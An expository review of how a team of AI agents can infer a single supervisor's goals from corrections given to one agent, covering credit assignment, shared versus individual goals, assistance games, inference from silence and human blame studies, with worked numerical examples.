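# How a team of AI agents should interpret one supervisor's corrections

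## The problem: one correction, several agents

One person often supervises several AI agents that work together, such as robots that carry a shared load or language-model programs that write different parts of the same software. The supervisor is the person whose judgement the whole team should follow. A correction is anything the supervisor does to change or criticise what an agent is doing, such as pushing it, taking over its controls, rating it or giving it an instruction. Supervisors can usually correct only one agent at a time, so a correction reaches one agent (the corrected agent) even when the reason for the correction concerns the whole team.

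In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) describe two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag towards a wet patch on the right of a table. The supervisor wants the bag on the left, clear of the cabinets and a hat, and neither squeezed nor stretched. Attending to both arms at once is difficult, so the supervisor pushes the arm nearest the wet patch. That arm moves away from the water but closer to the other arm, and the bag begins to crumple. The supervisor has to push the other arm to restore the bag's shape. A learning program that treats the first push as expressing everything the supervisor wants will wrongly infer that the bag's shape does not matter. Li and colleagues went on to examine this error in experiments with people.

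### Credit, scope and goal

The push on the arm raises three questions. The first is credit, or which agent's behaviour caused the trouble. The second is scope, or which agents should change because of the correction, whether just the corrected agent, some of the team or all of it. The third is what goal the supervisor has, which can have two layers. A shared goal, such as a dry, intact bag, applies to the whole team and so to every agent in it, while an individual goal applies to one agent because of its role, position or abilities.

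The corrected agent may have done nothing wrong. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) built a simulated firefighting team in which an aircraft cannot drop water while a ground unit is within one cell. The simulation has no human supervisor, but one who saw an aircraft pass over the flames without dropping water might reprimand it. The aircraft acted well given where the ground crew stood. The crew's move caused the failure, so the crew should change its behavior.

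Credit and scope can also differ when the corrected agent is at fault. Suppose a delivery robot drives across a flower bed and the supervisor stops it. Only that robot did the damage, but if its teammates follow the same rules, they will do the same on that route, so all of them should change. If the supervisor instead stops the robot for driving too fast while carrying glass, the others can continue as before.

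Even a team that has settled credit and scope may not know the supervisor's goal. Both arms might correctly conclude that their joint plan led to the wrong place and that both must move left. But the supervisor may want the arms to avoid the water, or may prefer the left side of the table. Both explanations fit the push, but they imply different behaviour tomorrow, when the table is dry.

A correction to one agent therefore looks like agent-level feedback, a separate judgement on each agent's behaviour. But the reason behind it may be closer to team-level feedback, a single judgement on the whole team's behaviour.

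### What a supervised team has to learn

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. A reward function scores behaviour numerically to represent a goal, and a learning agent adjusts its policy to raise the score. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes the standard model of a cooperative team in these terms. At each step, every agent picks an action based on its own past actions and observations. The world changes in response to all the actions together, and the team receives a single shared reward.

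In this model, each agent sees only part of the state of the world. The arm that nobody touched may detect some slack in the bag without any sign that a person caused it, so the agent that most needs to respond may not know that a correction took place.

The model also includes the reward function as part of the problem. A supervised team is not given that function, because it exists only in the supervisor's judgement. Reward inference estimates it from what the supervisor does or says. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formulates this task as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. A robot that sees someone reach for coffee every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself.

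Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that a person who performs the task as efficiently as possible, ignoring the robot, is generally not teaching it in the best way. It can be better to accept a worse result now to convey more information. A correction may likewise be meant partly to teach, and a robot that treats it as the supervisor's ideal behaviour can draw the wrong conclusion. With a single robot, however, every correction concerns that robot, so the question of scope does not arise.

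Credit assignment, which means dividing praise or blame for a joint result among the agents that produced it, is hard for a different reason. *COSAC* (2026), a paper on teams whose members act in sequence, describes it as underdetermined under a shared reward, because one number is compatible with many accounts of who contributed what. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) gives the simplest case, in which one agent helps, another does harm, and the two effects cancel in the team's reward. The problem is worse in a large team, where so many other processes affect the shared score that an agent can hardly detect the effect of its own actions.

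### Counterfactual credit

A widely used answer is to ask what would have happened had one agent acted differently while the others did the same. Wolpert and Tumer proposed a version of this measure in 1999, in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, and named it "wonderful life utility" after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be without him. In its common form, the counterfactual credit of agent i is

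D_i = G(a) − G(a with agent i's action replaced by a default)

where a is the list of actions that all the agents took, G is the team's score, and the default is some neutral action such as standing still.

Suppose two robots are clearing away dishes. Robot A puts away four plates. Robot B puts away two glasses and breaks three. The score is one point for each item put away, minus two for each breakage. The last column of the table gives the score for a supervisor who does not mind about the glasses.

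| What happens | Put away | Broken | Score if breakage counts | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both robots act | 6 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| A stands still, B acts | 2 | 3 | −4 | 2 |
| A acts, B stands still | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

If breakage counts, the team scores zero, and a shared reward gives both robots the same uninformative signal. With counterfactual credit, A earns 0 − (−4) = 4 and B earns 0 − 4 = −4.

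Credits of this kind don't always add up to the team's score. If two robots wipe the same spill, each earns zero, because the other would have cleaned it anyway. Similarly, in Moghaddasi's benchmark, an agent gets no credit if it treats the same ground in the same way as a teammate.

*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) warns that the choice of default matters too. Suppose that setting the grocery bag down in the wet loses 10 points and tearing it loses 20. Both arms move right, and the score is −10. If either arm had taken the default of standing still while the other kept moving, the bag would have torn. Each arm's credit is therefore −10 − (−20) = +10, so both are rewarded for carrying the groceries to the wrong place. One known remedy replaces the fixed default with an average over the actions the agent was likely to take, but it does little here because the fault lies in the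 arms' combined action, and almost anything one arm does alone pulls against the other. A supervisor who can push only one arm at a time has a similar problem, because the first push makes matters worse before the second can make them better.

A deeper limit is that G appears in both terms of the formula. Wolpert and Tumer considered it a strength that their measure requires only the system's history and G, not a model of how the system evolves. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the same idea to language-model teams by removing one agent and comparing results, using a joint score from an automatic verifier or task evaluator. Without that score, the credit cannot be calculated. In the table-clearing example, B's credit is −4 if breakage counts and 6 − 4 = +2 if it does not, even though the robots behaved identically in both cases. D_i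 measures each agent's effect on a known score and cannot be used to infer an unstated one.

We can infer from the supervisor's correction of B that B's credit is probably negative, and therefore that breakage probably counts, only if supervisors correct the agent with the lowest credit. If a supervisor instead corrects whichever robot is nearest or most likely to listen, the correction is much weaker evidence about the score.

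Credit is also hard to learn from experience, even when the score is fully known. Moghaddasi could restore any moment of a simulated fire, random events included, and replay it with one agent's action changed. Training on the exact one-step credit measured this way cut the burn score (a measure of burning time averaged over the map, where lower is better) from 26.6% under a shared reward to 20.9%. Training on credit estimated by a neural network did no better than the shared reward. Four such networks explained about 90% of the variation in the team's overall result, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times larger than the credit measured by replay. By analogy, a team that can predict how satisfied its supervisor will be may still have little idea which member is responsible.

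### Four possible responses

A team that receives a correction can change only the corrected agent, change every agent, estimate the scope, or ask.

The literal reading of a correction is to change only the corrected agent, which suits corrections that depend on that agent's role or position. This can also be enough when the reason for the correction is a shared goal, if the other agents adapt. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that guiding a whole team at once is often impractical. It gives the example of vehicles merging on a highway, where one car can be told to yield at the right moment and the surrounding cars can coordinate around it. The method gives a single agent an additional goal and relies on that agent's influence to steer the team towards one of several equally good ways of doing the main task.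 However, the designer states the additional goal in advance, so the agents never have to infer it.

Changing every agent is standard practice in robot fleets. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which covers 96 robots, human operators take over individual robots, and their actions train a policy that all the robots share. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) introduced the general setting, in which any robot can share what it learned from an intervention with the rest. This practice is reasonable under an assumption that *IIFL* (2023) makes explicit: the robots work in parallel on independent tasks that are identical except for their starting conditions, so what is right for one is right for all. The two arms with the grocery bag do not satisfy that assumption, and copying the push to the second arm helps only because both happen to need to go left.

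Estimating the scope of a correction means deciding case by case which agents it concerns. In *M3HF*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let a language model assign each human remark to particular agents or to the whole team. In their simulated kitchen, a person says that the red chef should be responsible for getting the onion, and the system gives that chef a new reward that rises as it approaches the onion. The person presumably also means that the other chef need not fetch onions, but a reward for the red chef alone does not express this. Wang and colleagues assume that the team's basic reward function is known and use the remarks to speed up learning, so their system has to work out whom a remark concerns but does not have to discover the supervisor's goal from scratch.

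Even a single agent has to estimate how many situations a correction covers. *RLVF* (2024) found that when existing methods succeeded in teaching a language model a piece of verbal feedback, the model also applied it to requests where it did not belong. *MindMemOS* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, detects users' corrections to the working agent and keeps those that concern only the current task out of long-term storage. A team has to work out how long a correction applies as well as which agents it applies to.

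The remaining option is to ask the supervisor. The model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allows for this, since a robot that does not know the reward function can benefit from asking. But a supervisor who has time to correct only one agent may not have time to answer questions from five. Asking makes most sense when the plausible readings of a correction would lead the team to act differently and a wrong guess would have serious consequences. The robots in *Fleet-DAgger* request help, but their requests bring a person to the controls without establishing why the intervention was necessary or which other agents it concerns.

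Several research fields offer parts of the answer. Work on human–robot interaction covers corrections and reward inference, mostly with one robot. Multi-agent reinforcement learning covers how to assign credit among agents, mostly with a known score. Research on robot fleets and swarms examines how a change in one machine reaches the others, and developers of language-model agents have to decide where to store what a user says. Some work also infers rewards for several agents. For example, *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, 2023) estimates the reward function of each member of a search-and-rescue team, but from the team's behaviour rather than a supervisor's corrections.

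These fields seldom cite one another. Li and colleagues' robots work as a team, but none of the 28 works they cite deals with credit assignment among agents. Moghaddasi's review of earlier work on credit does not discuss human corrections. Wang and colleagues are an exception, citing research on both human feedback and credit assignment.

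## What a correction can reveal in theory

A team learns something from a correction about what the supervisor wants from the corrected agent. How much it can learn about what the supervisor wants from the other agents depends on what it already assumed about the supervisor. A small model shows why.

### Shared and individual goals

Suppose a supervisor cares how far some robots keep from water. Let θ_i, the goal weight of agent i, measure how strongly the supervisor wants that agent to keep away. It has two parts:

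θ_i = s + d_i

Here the shared part s comes from the shared goal, and the individual part d_i comes from agent i's individual goal. If the supervisor cares about several features of behaviour, there is one such equation for each feature. Suppose also that how the supervisor corrects agent i depends only on θ_i, which is what the supervisor wants of that agent.

Adding any number δ to s and subtracting it from d_A, the individual part for agent A, leaves their sum θ_A unchanged, so every possible correction of A is exactly as probable as before. Corrections to A, however many, therefore give no evidence for one pair of values over the other. If θ_A = 3, the supervisor may want every robot to avoid water (s = 3, d_A = 0), or may want only A to avoid it because A has exposed wiring (s = 0, d_A = 3).

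Correcting every agent does not remove the ambiguity. Corrections to N agents determine the N sums s + d_i, but there are N + 1 unknowns, the shared part s and the N individual parts d_i. Adding δ to s and subtracting it from every d_i leaves all the sums unchanged. The corrections determine how the agents' goals differ, since θ_A − θ_B = d_A − d_B, but not how much the goals have in common.

The ambiguity is harmless if the supervisor has corrected every agent and the team will not change, because each agent needs only its own θ_i. The ambiguity matters for an agent the supervisor has not corrected, for a robot that joins later, and for A if it changes jobs.

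Corrections alone cannot separate s from the d_i, so the designer must add either a constraint or a prior. One constraint is that the individual parts add up to zero, which makes s the average of the θ_i. This is only a convention, though, and the "shared goal" then changes whenever the team's membership does. Knowledge of the task gives better constraints. If the designer knows that one robot has no special role, its individual part is zero and its corrections reveal s directly. A prior is a judgement made in advance about how likely different values of s and d_i are.

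Even θ_i can be hard to determine. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, determines the reward only up to an arbitrary choice of value function (the future reward expected from each situation). *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) resolves this kind of ambiguity by observing behaviour in several tasks. But more tasks do not help to separate s from d_i unless some of them change the agent's role, because θ_i is the same however it is divided between them.

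Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study a related separation. In their model, each agent's reward is its own intrinsic reward plus its level of altruism times the average intrinsic reward of its companions. They prove that watching a single group leaves the intrinsic rewards ambiguous, even to an observer who knows the altruism levels. Watching each agent in two groups determines its intrinsic reward up to a constant, provided that the change of companions sufficiently changes how the world responds to the agent's actions. In the best case, one extra agent and three groups are enough. The proof assumes that the agents know one another's intrinsic rewards and are in an equilibrium, where none can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

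When Villin and Dimitrakakis tried to build more altruistic agents using estimates that had not separated the two parts, the agents could end up working against the others.

Their remedy, regrouping the agents, does not carry over to the supervised team. If A works in two teams with shared goals s_1 and s_2, adding δ to both goals and subtracting it from every individual part still leaves each sum of shared and individual parts unchanged. Regrouping works in their model because an agent's companions affect what its actions achieve, so different rewards predict different behaviour. In the supervised team, it would help more to give A a job with no special requirements and see whether the supervisor still corrects it.

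### What a prior adds

The following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose the team believes that s and each d_i follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions centred on zero, with a variance of 4 for s and 1 for each d_i. The team therefore expects supervisors' shared goals to vary more than their individual ones. Each correction equals θ_i plus random noise with a variance of 1.

The supervisor gives A a correction of 3. The variances add up to 6, and the best estimate divides the correction in proportion to them. The shared part gets 4/6 of it, so s = 2. The individual part gets 1/6, so d_A = 0.5, and the remaining 0.5 counts as noise. Agent A should now act on a goal weight of 2.5, and agent B, which the supervisor has not corrected, on 2. In this model, the scope of a correction is a matter of degree, and B changes 80% as much as A.

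If the two goal variances are swapped, so that individual goals vary more, the same correction gives s = 0.5 and d_A = 2. B then changes only a fifth as much as A. This difference comes entirely from the prior.

The table returns to the original variances and shows what further corrections add.

| Corrections received | Estimate of s | Estimate of d_A | Estimate of d_B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to A | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
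| 3 to A, 3 to B | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 to A, −3 to B | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| An unlimited number to A, averaging 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

An equal correction to B raises the estimate of s, while an opposite one returns it to zero and makes the difference between the agents appear individual. In the last row, correcting A forever removes all doubt about θ_A but leaves the estimate of s at 2.4, the same as after correcting A and B once each. The variance of s is also 0.8 in both cases. The team therefore learns as much about what its agents have in common from one correction to a second agent as from any number of further corrections to the first.

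The calculation treats the two corrections as independent given the goals. They are not independent when the second correction repairs a side effect of the first, as it does when two arms hold one bag.

A team would also need values for its variances. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, estimate them as part of the inference. In their model, each demonstration of a task has its own reward function, drawn from an unknown common distribution. The demonstrations are evidence of how closely the reward functions are related, and estimating that relationship improves the estimate of each one. The model has the same structure of a shared part plus individual parts, but it covers separate demonstrations rather than a team corrected by a supervisor.

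Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf compared this approach with one that assumes a single reward function behind all the demonstrations. On randomly generated problems, the single-reward method slowly got worse as they added tasks, and the advantage of the method that allowed for differences grew. Applying every correction to every robot in a fleet makes the same single-reward assumption, so it is likely to cause the same kind of loss if the robots' goals differ.

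Variances are harder to learn from one supervisor. Once the team has allowed for noise, it can estimate how much individual goals vary from the spread of corrections across agents. But the supervisor has only one shared goal for each feature, and the team can learn little from a single value about how much shared goals vary. To learn that, it needs experience of other features, other tasks or other supervisors.

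### What silence reveals

The supervisor also provides evidence by not correcting an agent. According to *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), some researchers use "implicit feedback" to mean what a person implies by withholding feedback.

Suppose A and B both drive across a flower bed. The supervisor stops A, and B carries on. After the correction of A, the team thinks it equally likely that the reason is shared (and so applies to B) or individual to A. If the reason is shared, the supervisor will correct B with probability 0.8. If it is not, the supervisor will correct B with probability 0.1, for some other reason. No correction of B arrives. By Bayes' rule,

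P(shared | B not corrected) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.18

The silence has turned an even chance into less than one in five. But this assumes that the supervisor was watching B. If the supervisor watches B only 30% of the time, the chances of a correction fall to 0.24 and 0.03, and

P(shared | B not corrected) = 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.97) = 0.44

Inattention therefore removes most of the evidence from silence. A correction of B would have raised the probability to 0.89 at either level of attention, because a supervisor who corrects B must have been watching.

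Whether longer silences make up for this depends on how the supervisor's attention is distributed. If the supervisor has a separate 30% chance of looking at B on each occasion, six silences in a row are about as informative as one silence under full attention. But a supervisor who is busy with A may not look at B at all. If there is a 30% chance that the supervisor watches B throughout and a 70% chance that they never look, six silences leave the probability of a shared reason at 0.45. A team that counted them as six separate pieces of evidence would be far too confident that B was doing well.

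The supervisor's beliefs about the team matter too. A supervisor who expects B to learn from A's correction has no reason to repeat it. If the chance of correcting B is then 0.1 whether or not the reason for correcting A also applies to B, the supervisor's silence toward B isn't evidence either way, and the probability that the reason applies to B stays at 0.5.

Researchers have seen the meaning of silence change in this way with a single agent. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, describes work by Cederborg and colleagues (2015), who told some human trainers that the agent would take silence as approval and told others that it would take silence as disapproval. The instructions changed what silence meant, and the agent had to interpret it accordingly to perform well. The survey also cites a method that allows for trainers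 who are not paying attention. A team would need to allow for inattention to each agent, and would have to estimate how likely it is by observing how people supervise.

### When to ask

The team has to use its estimate of scope to decide which agents to change. Let p be the probability that the reason is shared. Suppose that changing every agent causes a loss of 10 if only A should have changed, and changing only A causes a loss of 4 if all of them should have changed. At p = 0.44, the expected loss is 0.56 × 10 = 5.6 for changing every agent and 0.44 × 4 = 1.76 for changing only A, so changing only A is better. A question that would settle whether the reason is shared is worth asking first if asking it causes a loss of less than 1.76.

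In general, with C_all for the cost of wrongly changing everyone and C_one for the cost of wrongly changing only one, the team should ask when

cost of asking < the smaller of (1 − p) × C_all and p × C_one

| What happened to B | p | Expected cost of changing all | Expected cost of changing only A | Ask if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 0.50 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| No correction, supervisor watching | 0.18 | 8.2 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
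| No correction, supervisor watching 30% of the time | 0.44 | 5.6 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| Corrected too | 0.89 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 1.1 |

With these losses, the team should change everyone only when p exceeds 10/14, or about 0.71. A shared reason can therefore be more likely than not, but still not likely enough to justify changing the whole team. Asking is most valuable when p is at this threshold, where the two mistakes have equal expected losses.

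The supervisor's answer may also be wrong or misunderstood. At p = 0.44, if the answer is correct nine times in ten, a team that follows it still has an expected loss of 0.74 from wrong answers, so the question is worth only 1.02.

The team might ask whether the supervisor was watching B, which seems easier to answer than a question about goals. A yes would lower p to 0.18, and a no would return it to 0.5. The team should still change only A in either case, so the answer wouldn't help with this decision. Asking whether the correction applies to B is better, because one of the possible answers would change what the team does.

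Common training methods can discourage AI assistants from asking questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns to produce outputs that people rate highly. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that aiming for a single highly rated response gives an assistant little reason to remain uncertain about what the user wants or to ask for clarification. The paper proposes assistance games as an alternative.

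### Assistance games with several assistants

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced a two-player model called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, now usually called an assistance game. The person is the principal and the robot is the assistant. Only the principal knows θ, a number or list of numbers that describes the goal. Both players see the state of the world and each other's actions. The assistant starts with a prior over θ and learns from what the principal does.

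An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows why a supervisor may choose to teach a robot. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips. A robot that sees this can tell that the person prefers paperclips but not by how much, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, their own two items are worth 0.04 less, but a robot that expects to be taught can infer that the person is nearly indifferent. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

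Assistance games are easier to solve than most problems in which players have different information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that any assistance game reduces to a decision problem for a single actor with incomplete information. The hidden part of that problem needs to contain only the state of the world and θ, and the assistant needs only the current state and its beliefs about θ to act optimally. The proof depends on θ being the only private information.

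With several assistants, that condition may fail. If every assistant sees every correction and they have agreed on a joint plan, the team can be treated as one assistant and the reduction still holds, though the number of possible actions multiplies. Five assistants with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. But if only the corrected assistant notices the correction, as when a person pushes one of two robot arms, the hidden part of the problem has to include what each assistant has seen, and the problem returns to the much harder general class. Assistants that immediately report every correction to one another avoid this, so communication within the team affects how hard the inference is as well as how well the team coordinates.

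A second change is that the supervisor's choice of whom to correct becomes a signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how much can depend on reading such choices well. In their example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. Placing a block at the side is the only sensible move for shape 1 and one of two equally sensible moves for shape 2. If the robot's initial probability for shape 1 is b, and it assumes that the person is simply building efficiently, then seeing the side move can raise the probability to at most

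2b / (1 + b)

When b is below one third, this limit is below one half. The robot therefore builds shape 2 whatever the person does, even if the person never makes a mistake. A robot that assumes the person is trying to be understood can do better. It can reason that someone who wanted shape 2 would have placed a block on top, because that move fits only shape 2. The side move must therefore mean shape 1. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning identifies the goal in one step in games where each goal can have its own distinguishing action.

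When a supervisor can correct only one agent at a time, there are generally too few possible corrections for each meaning to have its own. With two agents, a correction might concern A, B or both, but the supervisor can push only A or B. Two pushes cannot distinguish three meanings, however well the supervisor and the agents reason. With five agents, a correction might concern any of 31 combinations of agents, but there are only five agents to push. The supervisor needs a richer signal, such as a second correction, a difference in force or a few words.

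An assistant can generalise well from one correction, even a wordless one, if it has a good prior. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft without seeing the person's goal, which could be any of more than 10^400 possibilities. Their algorithm trains a neural network to predict rewards and the person's next actions, then plans by searching with those predictions. In tests, the assistant cut the number of blocks a simulated person had to place or break from 200 to 158, while the completed share of the house rose from 71% to 80%.

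In one case, the assistant had built the walls too high. A person broke a single block, and the assistant removed the others at that height. It could do so because it had trained on many houses, where walls follow regular patterns. That training served the same purpose as the prior in the Gaussian example. Because the assistant was working alone, it had to judge which blocks the correction applied to, but not which builders.

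*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with guarantees for repeated games of this type. The person's preference may change from round to round, but the sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins. Over many rounds, the two players' average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of policies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction if two classes of computational problem are different, as most researchers believe they are.

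The guarantee is less useful for a supervised team than it appears. The assistant sees the reward after each round, but a team usually sees only corrections. The bound also grows with the number of actions available to the assistant, and if a team takes the assistant's place, that number grows exponentially with the team's size.

A team of agents with one supervisor avoids the conflicts of interest that arise when one agent serves several people. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study a robot that serves many people with different preferences. Each person may gain by misrepresenting what they want. When people's demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does afterwards, the only deterministic rules that prevent such manipulation either allow just two outcomes or let one person decide. A single supervisor has no rivals and so lacks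 this incentive to mislead. The agents may have different goals, but all the goals belong to the supervisor, so the difficulty is learning what the supervisor wants.

### What behaviour the data must include

Another body of theory concerns what feedback a team needs before it can learn good behaviour. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider a fixed set of recordings of a team, arranged in pairs. Each pair has a label for every agent, indicating which recording has the higher total reward under that agent's own reward function. A label can be wrong, but this is less likely when the difference in total reward is larger.

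The aim is to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can increase its reward by changing only its own policy. The analysis assumes a "linear Markov game", where rewards and the chances of moving between states are weighted sums of known features, with unknown weights.

Zhang and colleagues prove that recordings of equilibrium behaviour alone are not enough. Their counterexample uses two games, each with two players who choose between two actions. One player tries to raise the score and the other to lower it.

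| Actions | Score in game 1 | Score in game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1, b1 | 0.5 (equilibrium) | 0.5 |
| a2, b2 | 0.5 | 0.5 (equilibrium) |
| a2, b1 | 1 | 0 |
| a1, b2 | 0 | 1 |

If the data contain only the first two rows, the games look identical, although their equilibria are different. The last two rows distinguish them, and in each, one player departs from the equilibrium while the other keeps to it. In their second theorem, Zhang and colleagues prove that an algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium from data that cover an equilibrium and all such departures by single agents, a condition called "unilateral coverage". That algorithm is too slow for practical use, so they used a different one in their experiments.

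The result resembles counterfactual credit, which also depends on changing one agent's action at a time. A supervisor who corrects one agent while the others carry on produces data on such changes. But if the supervisor corrects only A, the data contain only A's departures from what the team was already doing, which may not be an equilibrium.

The theorems need two qualifications for a cooperative team. First, the counterexample is a contest in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Second, if all the agents have the same reward function and the learner knows this, it can treat the team as one agent that chooses joint actions. In the single-agent case, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the data only needs to cover the best policy. When rewards may differ between agents, the data must also cover departures by single agents, so the amount of data a team needs depends on whether the supervisor's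 goals are shared.

An equilibrium may also be a poor result for the team. When a torn bag is worse than a wet one, the two arms heading for the wet patch are in equilibrium. Data on what happens whenever one arm alone changes course would confirm this but wouldn't show that both arms should have gone left.

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory with simulated preferences in several small games. They compared data sets of equal size in Overcooked, where two agents cook together.

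| Make-up of the data | Score in Overcooked |
|---|---|
| Expert pairs only | 3 |
| Three quarters expert pairs, one quarter random behaviour | 35 |
| Half expert pairs, one quarter an expert with a less skilled partner, one quarter random behaviour | 222 |
| Equal parts of expert pairs, mixed pairs, less skilled pairs and random behaviour | 239 |

Replacing some of the expert recordings with ones in which only one agent was less skilled raised the score from 35 to 222, though results varied widely between runs. The benefit did not extend to a task where agents spread out to cover landmarks, in which all four data sets gave almost the same score. In another task, where each agent knows only its partner's destination, adding random behaviour to expert data helped, but adding mixed pairs made no further difference.

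Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, object that unilateral coverage is circular, because you must already know the equilibrium to check whether the data cover departures from it. They instead require the data to cover a known reference policy and single-agent departures from it, and penalise each agent for departing from its reference policy. For a supervised team, the natural reference is its current behaviour, which is also the starting point for single-agent corrections.

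The theorem assumes one-step games and noisy observations of every agent's actual reward, rather than preferences or corrections. It also assumes that the true reward functions are among the candidates the learner considers. The error then shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n samples, but it grows exponentially with the number of agents unless the penalty becomes stricter. The method also includes the penalty when it finds an equilibrium, so it suits a team that needs adjustment better than one that needs an entirely new plan.

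Supervisors also make mistakes, including correcting the wrong agent. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) suppose that an attacker can see all the data and alter a fraction ε of it in any way. This covers honest errors as a milder case. Like Zhang and colleagues, they assume a linear Markov game and a label for every agent in every comparison. They measure the result by the Nash gap, which is the sum of what each agent could still gain by changing only its own policy.

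The part of the guaranteed gap that corruption causes grows almost in proportion to ε, the share of bad data, when the clean data cover all possible directions of behaviour. It grows with √ε when the data cover only an equilibrium and single-agent departures from it. Cutting ε from 4% to 1% reduces that part to about a quarter in the first case but only to half in the second. Both bounds also grow in proportion to the number of agents, and both algorithms are computationally intractable. Nika and colleagues give a much faster algorithm for a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which agents may coordinate their actions through a common signal. These results suit occasional errors. A supervisor who habitually corrects the nearest robot may misdirect most corrections, but the theorems hold only when ε is less than one half.

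*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (2026) studies a teacher who judges each agent separately, which is closer to the case of one supervisor. It proves that with unlimited comparisons, an agent's learned reward converges to the teacher's true criteria, up to a change of scale and a constant, provided the data cover every situation and action relevant to the agent's role. The paper acknowledges that this condition is idealised, and it recommends collecting new preferences as the agents' behaviour changes. But even with perfect convergence, the team would learn only θ_i for each agent and would still need a prior or a constraint to separate s from d_i.

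All three analyses of preferences assume that the team has a judgement of every agent whose reward it is trying to learn. But a supervisor who stops A gives no judgement of B. If the learner records B's missing label as approval, it treats B as checked even when the supervisor wasn't watching it. If the learner discards missing labels, it loses the evidence from times when the supervisor did watch B and was satisfied. To use missing labels properly, the learner needs information about which agents the supervisor was watching.

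## How people decide whom and when to correct

A team that treats corrections as evidence needs a model of the person who gives them. Most methods for learning from corrections assume that supervisors step in only when an agent is about to make a mistake, and that they can tell when one is. Methods that learn from ratings often assume that the same action always earns the same rating. A team must also assume that the supervisor corrects the agent whose behaviour caused the problem. Behavioural studies have partly tested these assumptions, mostly by asking people to judge other people or to supervise a single robot.

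### Whom people blame

In *Spreading the blame*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) had 69 people play ten rounds of a game with three computer teammates. Everyone had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram. The participant then saw each player's error and rated each player's responsibility for the team's win or loss from 0 to 10. Three groups of participants played under different rules for winning. Under one rule, the team lost if any player's count was off by more than two.

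Gerstenberg and Lagnado compared three models of these ratings. In the matching model, blame is proportional to a player's error. In the counterfactual model, a player gets full blame if a better answer from that player alone would have changed the result, and otherwise none. A player who could have changed the result in this way is called pivotal. The structural model, which Chockler and Halpern proposed in 2004, also blames players who came close to being pivotal:

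blame = 1 / (N + 1)

Here N is the smallest number of changes to the other players' results that would make this player pivotal. If no such changes would make the player pivotal, the player gets no blame. The table applies the models to an invented round that the team lost under the rule above, with blame on a scale of 0 to 10.

| Player | Error | Matching | Counterfactual | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
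| Ana | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Ben | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Cleo | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ana and Ben were both off by more than two, so the round would still have failed if only one of them had answered better. The counterfactual model therefore assigns no blame, just as two robots that wipe the same spill get no counterfactual credit. In the structural model, each person is one change away from being pivotal (the other would have had to do better), so each gets half of the full blame.

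The structural model fitted people's ratings best, with a median correlation of 0.61, against 0.46 for the counterfactual model and 0.42 for matching. It fitted best for 52 of the 69 participants, and matching fitted best for the other 17. Ratings also rose with the size of a player's error when the extra error made no difference to the result, so a supervisor may blame the robot with the most conspicuous mistake even if a smaller mistake did just as much harm.

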